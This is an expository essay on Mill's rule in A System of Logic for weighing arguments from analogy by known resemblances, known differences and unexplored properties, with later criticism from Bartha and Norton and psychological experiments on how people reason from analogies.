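# Mill's rule for judging analogies: resemblances, differences and what is still unknown

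## What Mill means by analogy, and the rule he gives

An argument from analogy starts from two things that are alike in some respects and concludes that they are probably alike in another. For example, the earth and Mars both travel round the sun and turn on an axis, and the earth supports life, so perhaps Mars does too. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued in roughly this way in 1785 that other planets may have inhabitants, and some writers today argue from the history of biological evolution to what training AI systems will produce. Such arguments range from nearly conclusive to nearly worthless. The English philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) gave a rule for judging them, which is that an analogy's strength depends on how much the two things are known to agree, compared first with how much they are known to differ, and then with how much about them is still unexamined.

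The rule comes from *A System of Logic*, which Mill published in 1843. McRae (1974), in *Mill's System of Logic*, calls it Mill's principal philosophical work and reports that he spent more time and effort thinking through its subjects than those of anything else he wrote. Mill intended to do for induction (reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones) what Aristotle had done for deduction when he drew up the rules of the syllogism. In the preface, Mill describes his aim more modestly, offering no new theory and wanting only to "embody and systematize" the best ideas of earlier writers and of accurate thinkers in the sciences. The rule for analogies is probably best read the same way, as an attempt to write down what careful people were already doing when they weighed a comparison.

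Mill went on revising the book for three decades. John Robson's scholarly edition, *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume VII* (1974), follows the changes from the proofs of 1843 to the eighth edition of 1872. Some of them were real changes of mind: in the first edition Mill charged the French mathematician Laplace with a basic fallacy about probability, and he later withdrew the charge. The chapter on analogy seems to have troubled him less. Two of the editions, set side by side, give the same argument in almost exactly the same words. (In one of them Mill declines to accept certain untestable hypotheses as "positive doctrines", in the other as "positive truths".)

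"Of Analogy" is chapter XX of Book III, the book on induction. In the previous chapter, which helps to explain this one, Mill considers how far a regularity can be extended beyond the region where people have observed it. If astronomers found a new planet among the known ones, Mill thinks it would very likely turn on its axis, because all the known planets do and because whatever set them turning probably acted across the whole space between them. He calls the new planet an "adjacent" case because it is close in place to the cases already observed. In "Of Analogy", he uses "adjacent" to describe cases with similar circumstances, and the question becomes how much similarity is enough.

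### Two uses of the word

Mill complains that people use no word more loosely than "analogy", and he begins by separating two of its uses.

In the older use, an analogy is a resemblance of relations, and the things related need not be alike themselves. This use came from mathematics, and Archbishop Whately, a logician of the generation before Mill, had adopted it. When the English called their country the mother country of its colonies, they meant that the colonies stood to England as children stand to a parent, and some went on to infer that the colonies owed it obedience or affection. Mill's other example is the argument that a nation will do best under an assembly its people elect, because joint-stock companies do best when the shareholders choose a committee to manage them. The resemblance is between the assembly's relation to the nation and the committee's relation to the company.

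Mill does not think such arguments are inherently weak. Their strength depends on whether the shared relation is what he calls the *material* circumstance, the one on which the consequences under discussion depend. The relation shared by Parliament and the board is that a few people manage affairs in which many have an interest. If someone can establish that this fact is the main cause of an administration being good or bad, the argument has the force of a rigorous induction. If nobody can, critics will say that the arguer has failed to prove the analogy. Mill notes that this wording implies that the analogy could not be resisted if it were proved.

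The word is more commonly used in a wider sense, for arguments from any sort of resemblance, whether in relations or in properties such as size, material or colour, provided that they do not amount to a complete induction. Mill uses the word in this sense, and his rule applies to all such arguments.

### What separates analogy from induction

Mill reduces analogical reasoning to a formula. If two things are alike in one or more respects, and something is true of the first, then it is true of the second as well. He calls the things A and B, and the property inferred *m*. In present-day terms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) also uses, A is the source case, the better-known one, in which *m* is present. B is the target case, about which the arguer wants to draw a conclusion. In Mill's recurring example, the source is the earth, the target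 is the moon, and the inferred property is having inhabitants.

He then points out that the formula fits every inference from experience, even the strictest, so it does not distinguish analogy from the rest. This follows from his view, as McRae explains it, that all inference runs from particular cases to particular cases, and that a general statement is only a register of such inferences and a guide for making more. His usual example was the Duke of Wellington, who was still alive when the book appeared. The evidence that the Duke would die was that John, Thomas and a great many others had died, and that he resembled them in being a man. This argument and the one from the earth to the moon both go from A to B by way of a resemblance, but nobody would trust them equally.

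A complete induction differs from an analogy in that someone has already compared instances and shown that the shared properties invariably go together with the inferred property, *m*. Mill names two of his experimental methods that might show this. The Method of Agreement compares cases in which an effect occurs and looks for the one circumstance they have in common. If six guests fall ill after a dinner and the only thing all six ate was the oysters, we suspect the oysters. The Method of Difference compares a case in which the effect occurs with one in which it does not, where the two are alike in everything but a single circumstance. If two guests ate identical meals except that one skipped the oysters, and only the one who ate them fell ill, the oysters had something to do with the illness. McRae describes Mill's methods as methods of elimination. An inquirer rules out whatever can be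 absent while the effect still occurs, and whatever cannot be ruled out has some lawful connection with the effect.

Where no one has been able to make such comparisons, an analogy supports a much weaker conclusion. On Mill's account, it shows only that *m* is more likely to be true of B, given that B agrees with A in some properties, than it would be if B resembled nothing known to possess *m*. This does not by itself make *m* likely, because an analogy can raise a very small probability to one that is still very small.

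### Ultimate and derivative properties

Mill holds that resemblance in one respect makes resemblance in another more likely, even if no one knows of any connection between the two. To explain why, he distinguishes ultimate properties, which are basic, from derivative properties, which follow from them.

Sugar tastes sweet, dissolves in tea and turns brown in a hot pan. All three properties follow from its chemical make-up, so for kitchen purposes the make-up is the ultimate property and the other three are derivative. If a cook found an unlabelled jar of white crystals and learned that they had the same make-up as sugar, she could expect them to have all the derivative properties too. More often she will know only one or two derivative properties, for instance that the crystals are sweet and dissolve. This gives her some reason to think that the make-up is the same, and therefore some reason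 to expect the crystals to brown, although she has never studied how sweetness and browning are related.

Mill allows that this reason is fallible. Different ultimate properties sometimes produce the same derivative property. For example, saccharin is sweet like sugar but does not turn to caramel.

The reasoning also requires that the inferred property be derivative. In his own example, Mill considers it reasonable to assume that having inhabitants is a consequence of other properties of the earth, though nobody can say which ones. If it were an ultimate property, depending on nothing else about the earth, we could not infer it from the earth's other features.

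### The rule

Mill sums this up in the third and last section of the chapter. The value of an argument from analogy depends on "the extent of ascertained resemblance", compared first with the differences already found and then with the "unexplored region" of properties that no one has ascertained.

There are three quantities here. Known resemblances are the properties that observers have found in both cases. Known differences are the properties that they have found in one case and found lacking in the other. The unexplored region is everything else about the two cases, all that nobody has yet looked into. (John Maynard Keynes, writing in 1921, renamed the known resemblances the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy, and many later philosophers use his terms.)

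Mill makes two comparisons between these quantities. The first, between the resemblances and the differences, determines whether the analogy supports the conclusion. It does if the resemblances preponderate, and it counts against the conclusion if the differences do. The second, between what is known and the unexplored region, determines how much weight that result deserves. Even a large preponderance can deserve very little trust when the known properties are a handful out of a multitude. Mill thought this was true of the planets most like the earth. He found a decided preponderance in favour of inhabitants but attached only "trifling weight" to it.

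Mill says that an analogy may come very near to a valid induction when the resemblance is very great, the known difference very small, and knowledge of the subject fairly extensive. Where nine in ten known properties agree, he gives odds of nine to one. His typical case is an effect whose cause is unknown but which has always appeared alongside a long list of conditions. If a new case meets all but one or two of those conditions, the inference that the effect will appear may be highly probable. He does not think that conclusions from analogy have any considerable value as evidence outside such close cases.

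### Where the rule applies

The rule covers a property only if we don't know whether it bears on *m*. This is easy to forget when listing resemblances.

A resemblance does not count as evidence if inquirers know that it has nothing to do with the inferred property, *m*. They may know this by elimination, having seen *m* persist where the shared property was missing, or they may deduce it from established laws. If the sugar and the mystery crystals both happen to be in blue jars, for example, that resemblance adds nothing to the case for browning. If all the shared properties are of this sort, however many there are, they provide no evidence, and Mill says the argument from analogy is "put out of court".

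An argument from resemblance also stops being an analogy if inquirers know that the resemblance is connected with the inferred property. If they have shown that *m* invariably accompanies a certain property, and B has that property, they can infer *m* by induction, without weighing likenesses against unlikenesses. The argument from boards of directors to Parliament would become an induction if someone proved that the shared relation is the material one.

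Analogy in Mill's sense lies between these two cases. The arguer supposes that *m* depends on some property of A (the relevant property) but does not know which one. After ruling out the properties known to be irrelevant, he is left with several candidates and no way to decide among them, and B has one or more of these. An argument from analogy is therefore somewhat temporary. Each discovery about what *m* depends on either rules out a resemblance or makes it the premise of a better argument, and an inquirer who learned enough would no longer need the analogy.

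### The guide-post

Mill writes that no competent inquirer will settle for an analogy, however probable it makes its conclusion, when a complete induction is within reach. The inquirer will treat the analogy as "a mere guide-post" that points to where more rigorous investigation should go. Mill thinks analogies have their highest scientific value in this role. Even a faint analogy, he says, may be of the greatest benefit to science if it gives someone a reason to try one experiment before another.

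A case from pharmacology that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes shows how an analogy can serve as a guide-post. In 1934 a researcher named Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds, similar in structure to morphine, as remedies for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect that researchers had previously observed only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that meperidine might also share morphine's narcotic effects. By Mill's rule this was at most a moderate analogy, since a curved tail has no obvious link with pain relief. But it gave Schaumann enough reason to test the compound further, and trials on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people established that it was an effective painkiller.

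This remark is in some tension with the rule. The rule grades analogies by degree, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly cites Mill as a classic source for the view that plausibility is a matter of probability. It contrasts this with the view that a plausible idea is only one that has passed a first screening and deserves investigation. Mill is much closer to the screening view when he praises faint analogies for suggesting experiments, because an analogy can give us reason to test an idea while adding hardly any probability to it. Which kind of plausibility an arguer has in mind matters most when no test is available. Mill thought the moon and the planets were beyond the reach of further observation and experiment, and he considered such slight probabilities about them no more than a theme for "the pleasant exercise of imagination".

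Mill gave the same qualified approval to scientific hypotheses that liken one kind of phenomenon to another, such as the theory, dominant in his day, that light is a wave. He would not accept that theory as established, since he did not think it could be finally tested. But he reasoned that a hypothesis that explains known facts and has correctly predicted new ones must at least be very similar to the truth, and that working out its consequences is as good a way as any of finding experiments to try. If inquirers mistake such a hypothesis for established truth, however, they stop looking for other analogies that might serve them better. Some nineteenth-century physicists, for example, thought atoms gave off light much as tuning forks give off sound, and they searched the lines of the spectrum for the frequency patterns that a vibrating fork would produce. They worked from this comparison for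 many years, until quantum theory explained the lines in an entirely different way.

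## How a shared property supports the conclusion

Suppose one vineyard makes unusually good wine and nobody knows why. It has chalky soil, a south-facing slope and old vines. A second vineyard, which hasn't produced any wine yet, also has chalky soil and a south-facing slope, but its vines are young. In *A System of Logic*, Mill holds that each of these resemblances gives us some reason to expect good wine from the second vineyard, unless we know that it has nothing to do with the wine. The soil and the slope each support the conclusion if they might affect the wine, even if we don't know that they do.

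Mill's first reason is that the quality of the wine must depend on something about the first vineyard. We can rule out whatever we know to be irrelevant, such as the colour of the gate, since vineyards with gates of every colour make good wine. That leaves the soil, the slope and the age of the vines, and the second vineyard shares two of the three. If the quality depends on either of those two, the second vineyard has what it needs. It is therefore more likely to make good wine than a vineyard that doesn't resemble any good vineyard at all.

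This reasoning helps only if the cause is among the properties we have noticed. The wine might depend on a yeast in the cellar that no one has examined, and then shared soil would not support the conclusion by itself. Mill's second reason, that properties tend to occur together, covers this possibility.

### One resemblance as a sign of others

Mill relies on his distinction between ultimate and derivative properties. He argues that if B had all of A's ultimate properties, it would certainly have the inferred property, *m*, because *m* follows from some of them. Each resemblance we find brings the conclusion nearer to that certainty.

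As with the sugar and the unlabelled crystals, a shared derivative property suggests a shared ultimate one, along with the other properties that follow from it, which may include *m*. Suppose rainwater drains quickly from both vineyards. A likely explanation is that the same kind of rock lies beneath them, though nobody has dug to check. If so, the roots may run equally deep in both, and deep roots may be the reason the wine is good.

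Mill concludes that every resemblance is a reason to expect "an indefinite number of other resemblances". The resemblance we are looking for will therefore occur more often among things we know to be alike than among things we don't.

This is reasonable as a claim about averages, but it is less secure when we apply it to one particular property. Identical twins share their eye colour, their blood group and much else, and each likeness we discover should lead us to expect more. But none of these likenesses gives us much reason to think that if one twin has a scar on his left knee, the other has one too, because we know that scars come from accidents, which twins don't share. A resemblance supports *m* in the way Mill describes only if we have no reason to think that *m* is unlike the properties that similar things usually share.

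How much support a resemblance adds can depend on which other resemblances are already known. In a note to a later chapter, Mill points out that a diamond has the colour and brightness of the paste that jewellers use for false diamonds, and the eight-sided crystal form of alum and magnetic iron ore. A stone with only the brightness might be paste, and one with only the form might be alum, but a stone with both is a diamond, and we can infer that it will burn. The second resemblance adds far more support than the first because it rules out the alternatives that the first left open.

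### Newton's guess about the diamond

Mill discusses diamond in a footnote to his argument from ultimate and derivative properties. Isaac Newton noticed that diamond, like combustible substances, bends light very strongly for its density, and he guessed that it would burn. On similar grounds he guessed that water, which doesn't burn, contains an ingredient that does. Experiments later proved him right both times, and people gave him great credit for his foresight.

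Mill is more cautious. He considers it uncertain whether Newton had anticipated a law of nature, because scientists had still found no real connection between burning and bending light. Unless the two properties have a common source, Newton was just lucky. Two correct guesses are too few to settle the matter. Settling it would mean testing many substances that bend light strongly to see how many of them burn. That would be an induction, and it would make the analogy unnecessary.

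So the footnote is an awkward illustration of the argument it accompanies. It shows that someone can reach a true conclusion from a shared property with no known link to the inferred one, but not that the shared property deserved any weight.

### Swans and line segments

Paul Bartha, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on analogy, tests Mill's view by stating it as an explicit rule. Let *n* be the number of known resemblances between source and target, *r* the number of properties that the source has and the target lacks, and *s* the number that the target has and the source lacks. Under the rule, if *n* is at least 1 and there is no reason to think otherwise, we should infer that the target has the property in question, with a degree of support *p* greater than zero. *p* rises as *n* rises, and falls as *r* or *s* rises.

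Bartha thinks this rule is hopeless because it justifies too much. He uses an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, which compares the relation "has the same colour as" among swans with the relation "is congruent with" (has the same length as) among line segments. These relations are alike in three ways. Everything stands in the relation to itself. If one thing stands in it to a second, the second stands in it to the first. And if the first stands in it to the second and the second to a third, the first stands in it to the third. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, so the rule gives some support for thinking that congruent line segments do too, which is absurd.

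Mill's own rule doesn't have this consequence. He requires that the shared properties not be ones we know to be unconnected with *m*, and we know that these are unconnected. The relation "was born on the same day of the week as" also has all three features, and people born on a Tuesday don't flock together. That is elimination of just the sort Mill describes, since the shared features are present and the clustering is absent. Bartha himself says that we know in advance that the resemblance is irrelevant. When he quotes Mill's claim that every resemblance adds probability, he even inserts the words "not known to be irrelevant" in brackets, but he leaves that condition out of the rule he builds. (A generous reader might find room for it in the phrase about reasons for thinking otherwise.)

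The example therefore refutes Bartha's rule but not Mill's. But Bartha's more general conclusion does apply to Mill's rule. Whether a resemblance is relevant depends on the subject, on what people know at the time, and on the details of the argument, and no simple rule can supply that information. Anyone using Mill's rule must first sort the resemblances, which takes a good deal of knowledge of chemistry, zoology or viticulture.

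### When nobody knows whether a resemblance matters

The exclusion doesn't help with resemblances whose relevance is unknown, which are the ones Mill's rule is about. He treats each of them as slightly favourable to the conclusion but doesn't say how slightly. When he lists the moon's likenesses to the earth, he insists that they make lunar inhabitants more probable than they would otherwise be, but adds that it would be useless to estimate by how much. A critic could accept all of this and still think that the resemblances together add too little support to matter.

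It is also odd to let ignorance decide what counts as evidence. A visitor who knows nothing about wine can't rule out that the green gate matters, so if the second vineyard had one too, he would count it as evidence, though an expert wouldn't. The visitor may seem to get a stronger argument by knowing less.

This is less of a problem than it looks, because how probable something is for a person always depends on what they know. Learning more can also strengthen the analogy as easily as weaken it. If the expert discovers that soil makes no difference, the second vineyard loses one of its two advantages, but if she discovers that the age of the vines makes no difference, it loses its one known disadvantage.

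But Mill's discount for the unexplored region doesn't fully cover this kind of ignorance, because that region consists of properties nobody has ascertained. We might find every property of both vineyards that a survey could reveal and still not know which of them makes the wine good. We would then have a long list of resemblances and a small discount, but we should still be cautious.

In practice we usually know something about which resemblances are relevant. *Structure in Category-Based Induction* (Wu and Gentner, 1998) describes an experiment in which Heit and Rubinstein asked people how likely it was that whales travel in a zig-zag path. People thought it more likely after hearing that tuna do so than after hearing that bears do. Bears would be the better comparison for a question about anatomy, since they and whales are both mammals, but for a question about movement it matters more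 that whales and tuna both swim. The participants presumably had no idea what makes a tuna zig-zag, but they knew roughly what sort of property it would depend on. Mill sorts resemblances into those we know to be connected with *m*, those we know to be unconnected and all the rest. He has no separate place for partial knowledge of relevance, though it would be sensible to give some of the rest more weight than others.

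According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a stricter standard in 1966, requiring a causal relation in the source case between the shared properties and the inferred one. This would rule out the green gate argument, but also many respectable ones. Mathematicians reason by analogy about things that have no causes. Benjamin Franklin listed the likenesses between lightning and laboratory electricity and correctly predicted from them that metal points would attract lightning, without knowing of any causal connection.

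### Norton's local facts

John Norton, another philosopher of science, thinks that adding conditions to a general rule is a waste of effort. *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) explains his position and replies to it. Norton starts from a simple form of argument much like Mill's formula. He grants that this form has been productive in the history of science, but argues that it has obvious counterexamples and that each condition philosophers add to deal with them leaves another gap for the user to fill by judgement. A valid deductive form, by contrast, never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, whatever the subject.

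Norton concludes that an analogy is justified by some particular fact about the two things, which he calls the fact of analogy, and never by its form. His simplest example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. In 1610 Galileo watched through a telescope as the edge of the sunlight moved across the moon's surface. Bright points appeared ahead of the edge and later joined it. On earth the rising sun lights the mountain tops while the plains are still dark, so Galileo inferred that the points were mountain tops, and he made a reasonably good estimate of their height. In Norton's view, this inference relies on the fact that shadows form in the same way in both places, because light travels in straight lines, and doesn't require a list of ways in which the moon is like the earth.

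Mill could accept nearly all of this, though he would call Galileo's argument an induction, because the laws of light connect the bright points with the mountains. He and Norton disagree about cases where no such connecting fact is known. Mill thinks a small probability remains, whereas Norton thinks the arguer has no warrant.

An analogy can support a conclusion even if we don't know exactly how the shared properties determine it. Bartha adapts an example from Davies and Russell, who worked on analogy in computer science. Suppose that a used car's price depends entirely on its age, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history. If two cars match in all six respects and we know the price of one, we know the price of the other, even if we have no formula for calculating it. Resemblances outside this list, such as both cars having once belonged to dentists, add no further support.

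In his reply, Bartha agrees with Norton that there is no universal rule of analogy, but objects that Norton's account fits only cases where inquirers already have the connecting fact, which is often what they are trying to find. For example, the three medians of a triangle (the lines from each corner to the middle of the opposite side) meet at a single point. A mathematician might guess from this that the four medians of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces, do too. The guess is reasonable before she has a theorem that covers both shapes, and once she has one she no longer needs the analogy. Archaeologists are in a similar position when they interpret ancient rock art by comparing it with the religious imagery of the San people of southern Africa, because it is very hard to state a generalisation that covers both and is precise enough to support the conclusion.

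Bartha's own test starts with the critical factors, the features of the source case that play an essential part in explaining or producing the inferred property. The analogy passes if the target has at least one of them and isn't known to lack any. Passing shows only that the conclusion is worth investigating, which is less than Mill promises. But the test requires more than Mill does at the start, because the arguer must explain how the relevant features of the source are connected. The owner of the second vineyard would have to explain how chalk helps to make good wine before the chalk could support the conclusion. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, describes this as an intermediate approach, with different guidelines for different types of argument, such as mathematical and explanatory analogies. It lies between a single logic of analogy and Norton's reliance on purely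 local facts.

Norton's criticism exposes a weakness in Mill's argument, though perhaps not a fatal one. He denies that there is any universal principle that things that share some properties must share others. Mill needs only the weaker principle that they are more likely to, but even this holds much better in some cases than in others. Two samples of a white powder that melt at the same temperature probably share many other properties, while two people with the same surname and birthday may share very few. How much a resemblance is worth depends on how tightly properties of that sort cluster, which is a local fact of the kind Norton has in mind. Hesse came to a similar view. As Bartha reports, she wrote in 1988 that we can justify analogical inference only by stating what we must presuppose for it to work, and she thought we must presuppose that properties cluster.

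### The argument from design

Mill returned to the border between analogy and induction in "Theism", published in 1874, the year after he died. There he examined the argument that nature resembles the things people make, and so must also have an intelligent maker. David Hume had treated this argument as a weak analogy. Mill thought it would have some weight even as an analogy, but he classed it as an induction because of the special character of the resemblances. The parts of an eye, for example, work together to an end, which is sight. In his view, experience connects this kind of arrangement with an intelligent origin.

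The argument for a designer can still be unsound. Mill allowed that natural selection, if it could produce eyes, would greatly weaken the evidence for a designer. By his definition, a complete induction requires that the shared property always goes together with the inferred one. If a process without a mind can arrange parts for an end, such an arrangement doesn't always come from a mind, and the argument is closer to an analogy.

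### How people judge such arguments

Psychologists have studied whether people find an argument stronger when they hear of more shared features. Wu and Gentner describe a 1996 study in which Lassaline asked people to rate arguments about invented animals. In one, Animals A and B both have poor immunity, B has a keen sense of smell, and the conclusion is that A does too. People rated the argument as stronger when Lassaline added that B's poor immunity causes its keen sense of smell. They also gave higher ratings when she added shared features with no apparent connection to smell, such as muscular forearms.

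We should expect the second of these results if people reason as Mill recommends. Lassaline didn't test whether a causal link counts for more than additional shared features, so Wu and Gentner compared the two directly. They gave 16 students descriptions of three invented animals and asked them to infer one property of the third. The third animal shared one feature with the first, and it had a condition that, according to the description of the second, causes another property. Thirteen of the 16 students chose the causal inference on at least 13 of the 16 trials.

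In a second experiment, with 16 new participants, Wu and Gentner made the number of shared features count against the causal answer. The third animal now shared two of the first animal's three features and only one of the second's. They also swapped the properties, so that the one presented as an effect to half the participants was only a list item for the other half. Fourteen of the 16 participants chose the causal inference on at least 11 of 12 trials, and only one showed a clear preference for the animal with more shared features. The groups in these experiments were small and came from a single university, but the preference was very strong. It fits Mill's view that a known connection should take precedence over any number of resemblances.

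The effect of the muscular forearms is harder to interpret. *A Relevance Theory of Induction* proposes that people assume an argument's premises are informative about its conclusion. On that account, Lassaline's participants may have supposed that the forearms mattered somehow because the argument mentioned them. If so, we can learn little from the result about how much support they think a bare resemblance gives.

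An arguer often starts from the likenesses that are easiest to notice, whether or not the conclusion depends on them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a study in which participants had to make up a persuasive analogy for a situation that matched the plot of a popular film they had seen. When the situation also looked like the film on the surface, 70 per cent used the film, compared with 30 per cent when it didn't.

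None of this can show that Mill's rule is correct. Bartha notes in his 2015 paper that the same mental processes produce both good and bad analogies, so we can't tell which are good by describing those processes. Mill made much the same point about the belief that every event has a cause. Some philosophers had defended it on the ground that everyone holds it by instinct, and he answered that "belief is not proof". The animals in these experiments are also invented, so no answer about whether Animal A has a good nose can be scored as right or wrong. Mill claims that the property we are looking for turns up more often among things that are alike in other ways. To test that, we would need to count how often real animals that share a few features also share another.

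## How a known difference counts against it

The second vineyard in the earlier example shares the chalky soil and south-facing slope of the first, but its vines are young. If nobody knows whether the age of the vines affects the wine, Mill counts their youth as evidence against the inference, just as he counts the chalk as evidence for it. Every proven difference between source and target is what he calls a "counter-probability", a reason to think that the target lacks the inferred property, *m*.

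David Hume had taken much the same view in his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), where he wrote that if you depart at all from the similarity of the cases, you "diminish proportionably the evidence" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Mill is a little more careful. He describes the counter-probability as "of the same nature" as the support that a resemblance gives, so presumably a difference that we know to be irrelevant to *m* doesn't count either.

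### Why known differences suggest unknown ones

Mill reasons that things with different ultimate properties will, on the whole, differ at least as much in their derivative properties. He also expects the differences we haven't discovered to "bear some proportion", on average, to those we have. If the cook's white crystals taste bitter, she should expect them to differ from sugar in other ways too, and they may well not brown in the pan.

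In one respect, we can learn more from a difference than from a resemblance. Anything with sugar's chemical make-up tastes sweet, so bitter crystals must have some other make-up. Sweet crystals could be sugar or something else, such as saccharin. A difference in a derivative property therefore proves that some ultimate property differs, whereas a shared derivative property only suggests a shared ultimate one. The proof holds only if circumstances are the same, because sugar kept in a damp cupboard forms lumps but is still sugar. Even then, the difference alone doesn't show whether *m* depends on the ultimate property that differs.

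The claim about averages is least reliable where something has selected for *m*. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch differ in almost every part, but both tell the time because their makers designed them to. Someone who knew only pendulum clocks and counted the differences would conclude that the watch probably doesn't tell the time. Natural selection can have the same result. The wings of bats and bees have very little in common, but both animals fly.

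Mill counts a preponderance of differences over agreements as evidence against *m*. This seems too strong. Suppose Anna is right-handed, and a stranger differs from her in age, sex, nationality and occupation. The stranger is still probably right-handed, because most people are. The differences remove any special reason to expect the stranger to be like Anna, so the probability is about what it would be if we had never heard of her. Differences make *m* improbable only if *m* is rare among things unlike the source, which we would have to learn in some other way.

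### The moon

Mill's main example is the argument that the moon has inhabitants because the earth does. He begins with the resemblances. The moon, like the earth, is solid, opaque and nearly spherical. It seems to have active volcanoes, or to have had them once. It receives about as much heat and light from the sun as the earth does, and it turns on its axis. Its materials gravitate and obey all the laws that follow from gravitation.

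Mill then lists the differences between the moon and the earth. The moon is smaller, and its surface is more uneven and looks volcanic all over. It has no clouds and no atmosphere thick enough to bend light, so astronomers had concluded that it has no water. Mill limits the claim about the atmosphere to the side that faces the earth, because nobody had seen the other side.

Mill first concludes that these differences, "considered merely as such", might balance the resemblances. Analogy would then give us no reason to believe or disbelieve in lunar inhabitants. He doesn't explain how he weighed the differences against the resemblances, and it isn't obvious how anyone could count such properties.

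But Mill also considers how particular differences bear on the possibility of life. The moon lacks things that are indispensable to animal life on earth, such as air and water. Any life on the moon must therefore have causes totally different from those of life here. It would result from the ways the moon differs from the earth, not from the ways they agree. Mill concludes that all the resemblances, which had counted in favour of inhabitants, now count against them. The more the moon is like the earth in other respects, the less reason we have to think that anything lives there.

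### Missing a necessary condition

Mill's reasoning applies whenever *m* depends, in the source case, on a condition that the target lacks. Then *m* can't arise in the target as it does in the source. If the target has *m* at all, something else must produce it, and Mill assumes the source lacks this other cause. Each further resemblance between the two leaves fewer differences that could produce *m*, and so makes *m* less likely in the target.

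Suppose one house is warm because it has a boiler, and the house next door has no boiler. The second house might still be warm if it has a wood stove. But if we learn that, like the first house, it has no stove, we have less reason to expect it to be warm. This resemblance counts against the conclusion that the second house is warm, as Mill says it should.

The rule requires the missing condition to be necessary for the way *m* arises in the source, but not for *m* everywhere. If life were impossible anywhere without water, a waterless moon would be lifeless however much it otherwise resembled the earth. Mill doesn't claim to know that life always needs water. All the evidence that animals need water came from the earth, and in the previous chapter he argues that when we don't understand the causes of a regularity, we can't safely extend it far beyond the cases we have observed. So he says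 only that life on the moon would need different causes from life on earth.

The assumption that these other causes must lie among the differences is less secure. Mill doesn't defend it, but there is a fairly good argument for it. If the features that the moon shares with the earth were enough to produce life without water, we might expect to find some life of that kind here, and nobody has. But this argument fails if the condition the target lacks stops the other cause from operating in the source. Suppose both houses have fireplaces, and the people in the first never light theirs because they have a boiler. Their neighbours have no boiler, so they light a fire every evening. The second house is warm because of something it shares with the first. Similarly, creatures that need water might have crowded out any other kind of life on earth.

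Mill also goes too far when he says that *all* the resemblances count against *m*. Some of them may be things that any cause of *m* would need. Take a hundred houses without boilers, of which 20 have stoves, 50 have good insulation and 10 have both. Suppose that only the 10 with both are warm. A house picked at random from the hundred has a 10 per cent chance of being warm. Our source, the house with the boiler, has good insulation and no stove. If we learn that the house we picked, like the source, has no stove, the chance falls to zero. If we learn instead that it, like the source, has good insulation, the chance rises to 20 per cent, because 10 of the 50 insulated houses are warm. In the moon example, sunlight might have the same role as insulation, since any sort of life would plausibly need a source of energy. If so, the moon's sunlight still counts in favour of inhabitants after the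 reversal.

So the rule holds only for resemblances that exclude other ways of producing *m*. It is still a useful warning, because a world exactly like the earth but without water would be a poor place to look for life, even though a simple count of resemblances would make it an excellent analogy.

In the moon example, one fact about water changes whether several other points count for or against the conclusion. We therefore can't weigh each point separately and add up the results, as we could with items on a pair of scales, where each has a fixed weight and stays in its own pan whatever else is there. We first need to check whether the target lacks anything that *m* requires.

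This fits the limits Mill sets on his rule, because people already knew that animals need water. He sets this knowledge aside to reach his first verdict, then uses it to reach his second.

### When the source contains a hindrance

A difference can also make *m* more likely, if the target lacks something that hinders *m* in the source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses McKay's 1993 argument that, since microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, simple forms of life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago than it is today. Freezing temperatures make life harder, and the Antarctic microbes survive in spite of them. The argument therefore supports life on ancient Mars more strongly than life on Mars now, although ancient Mars was less like Antarctica in temperature.

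Mill doesn't discuss this possibility in his chapter. If we knew that cold hinders life, he could say that we were now reasoning by induction rather than analogy. If we didn't know, he would have us count the warmth of ancient Mars as a small reason against life there, and we would be wrong without realising it. The mistake is hard to avoid, because we can't tell whether a property helps or hinders just by noticing that two things share it.

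Psychologists have studied whether people allow for this when they reason by analogy. Holyoak, Lee and Lu (2010) distinguish generative causes, which make things happen, from preventive causes, which stop them from happening. In a 2008 experiment on this distinction, Hee Seung Lee and Keith Holyoak described a source animal that had a certain effect, two properties that each tend to cause it, and one that tends to prevent it. They also described a target animal that shared some or all of these three properties. Some participants rated how similar the animals were, and others judged how likely the target was to have the effect. When the target shared the preventive property, participants rated the animals as more similar but judged the effect less likely.

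Colhoun and Gentner (2009), in *Inference processes in causal analogies*, repeated the experiment with 70 students at Northwestern University. Thirty-six rated similarity and 34 rated the likelihood of the effect, each for nine pairs of animals. These were the average ratings in the repeat experiment:

| Properties the target shared with the source | Similarity | Likelihood of the effect |
|---|---|---|
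| Both causes and the preventive property | 7.53 | 74.4 |
| Both causes only | 6.35 | 89.4 |
| One cause and the preventive property | 5.01 | 46.1 |

Removing either a cause or the preventive property from the target that shares all three properties makes the animals less similar. But removing a cause lowers the rating for the effect by about 28 points, while removing the preventive property raises it by 15. A rule that subtracted something for every difference would wrongly predict a lower rating in the second case.

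Colhoun and Gentner object to judging an analogy by this one inference. We can also infer from the source, for instance, that a certain property tends to prevent the effect in the target. They gave 22 more students a list of four or five possible inferences for each pair and asked which were probably true. On average, the students accepted 81 per cent of the inferences when the target shared all three properties, 54 per cent when it shared only the two causes, and 41 per cent when it shared one cause and the preventive property. This is the same order as for similarity. (The lists for the less similar targets included an extra item that almost nobody accepted. Without it the averages are about 67 and 50 per cent, and the order stays the same.)

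This is a reasonable point about how much we can learn from an analogy as a whole, but it doesn't help a rule like Mill's, which is about one inferred property at a time. The students in this second study still accepted the effect most often when the preventive property was absent, 86 per cent of the time compared with 65 per cent when the target shared every property. Colhoun and Gentner's explanation is that people use the analogy to work out what causes what in the target, and then use ordinary causal reasoning to decide whether the effect will occur. Mill would probably have agreed, since he thought that reasoning from known causal connections is more than analogy. But the experimenters told the participants what each property tends to do, so the results can't show how people treat a difference whose bearing on *m* is unknown.

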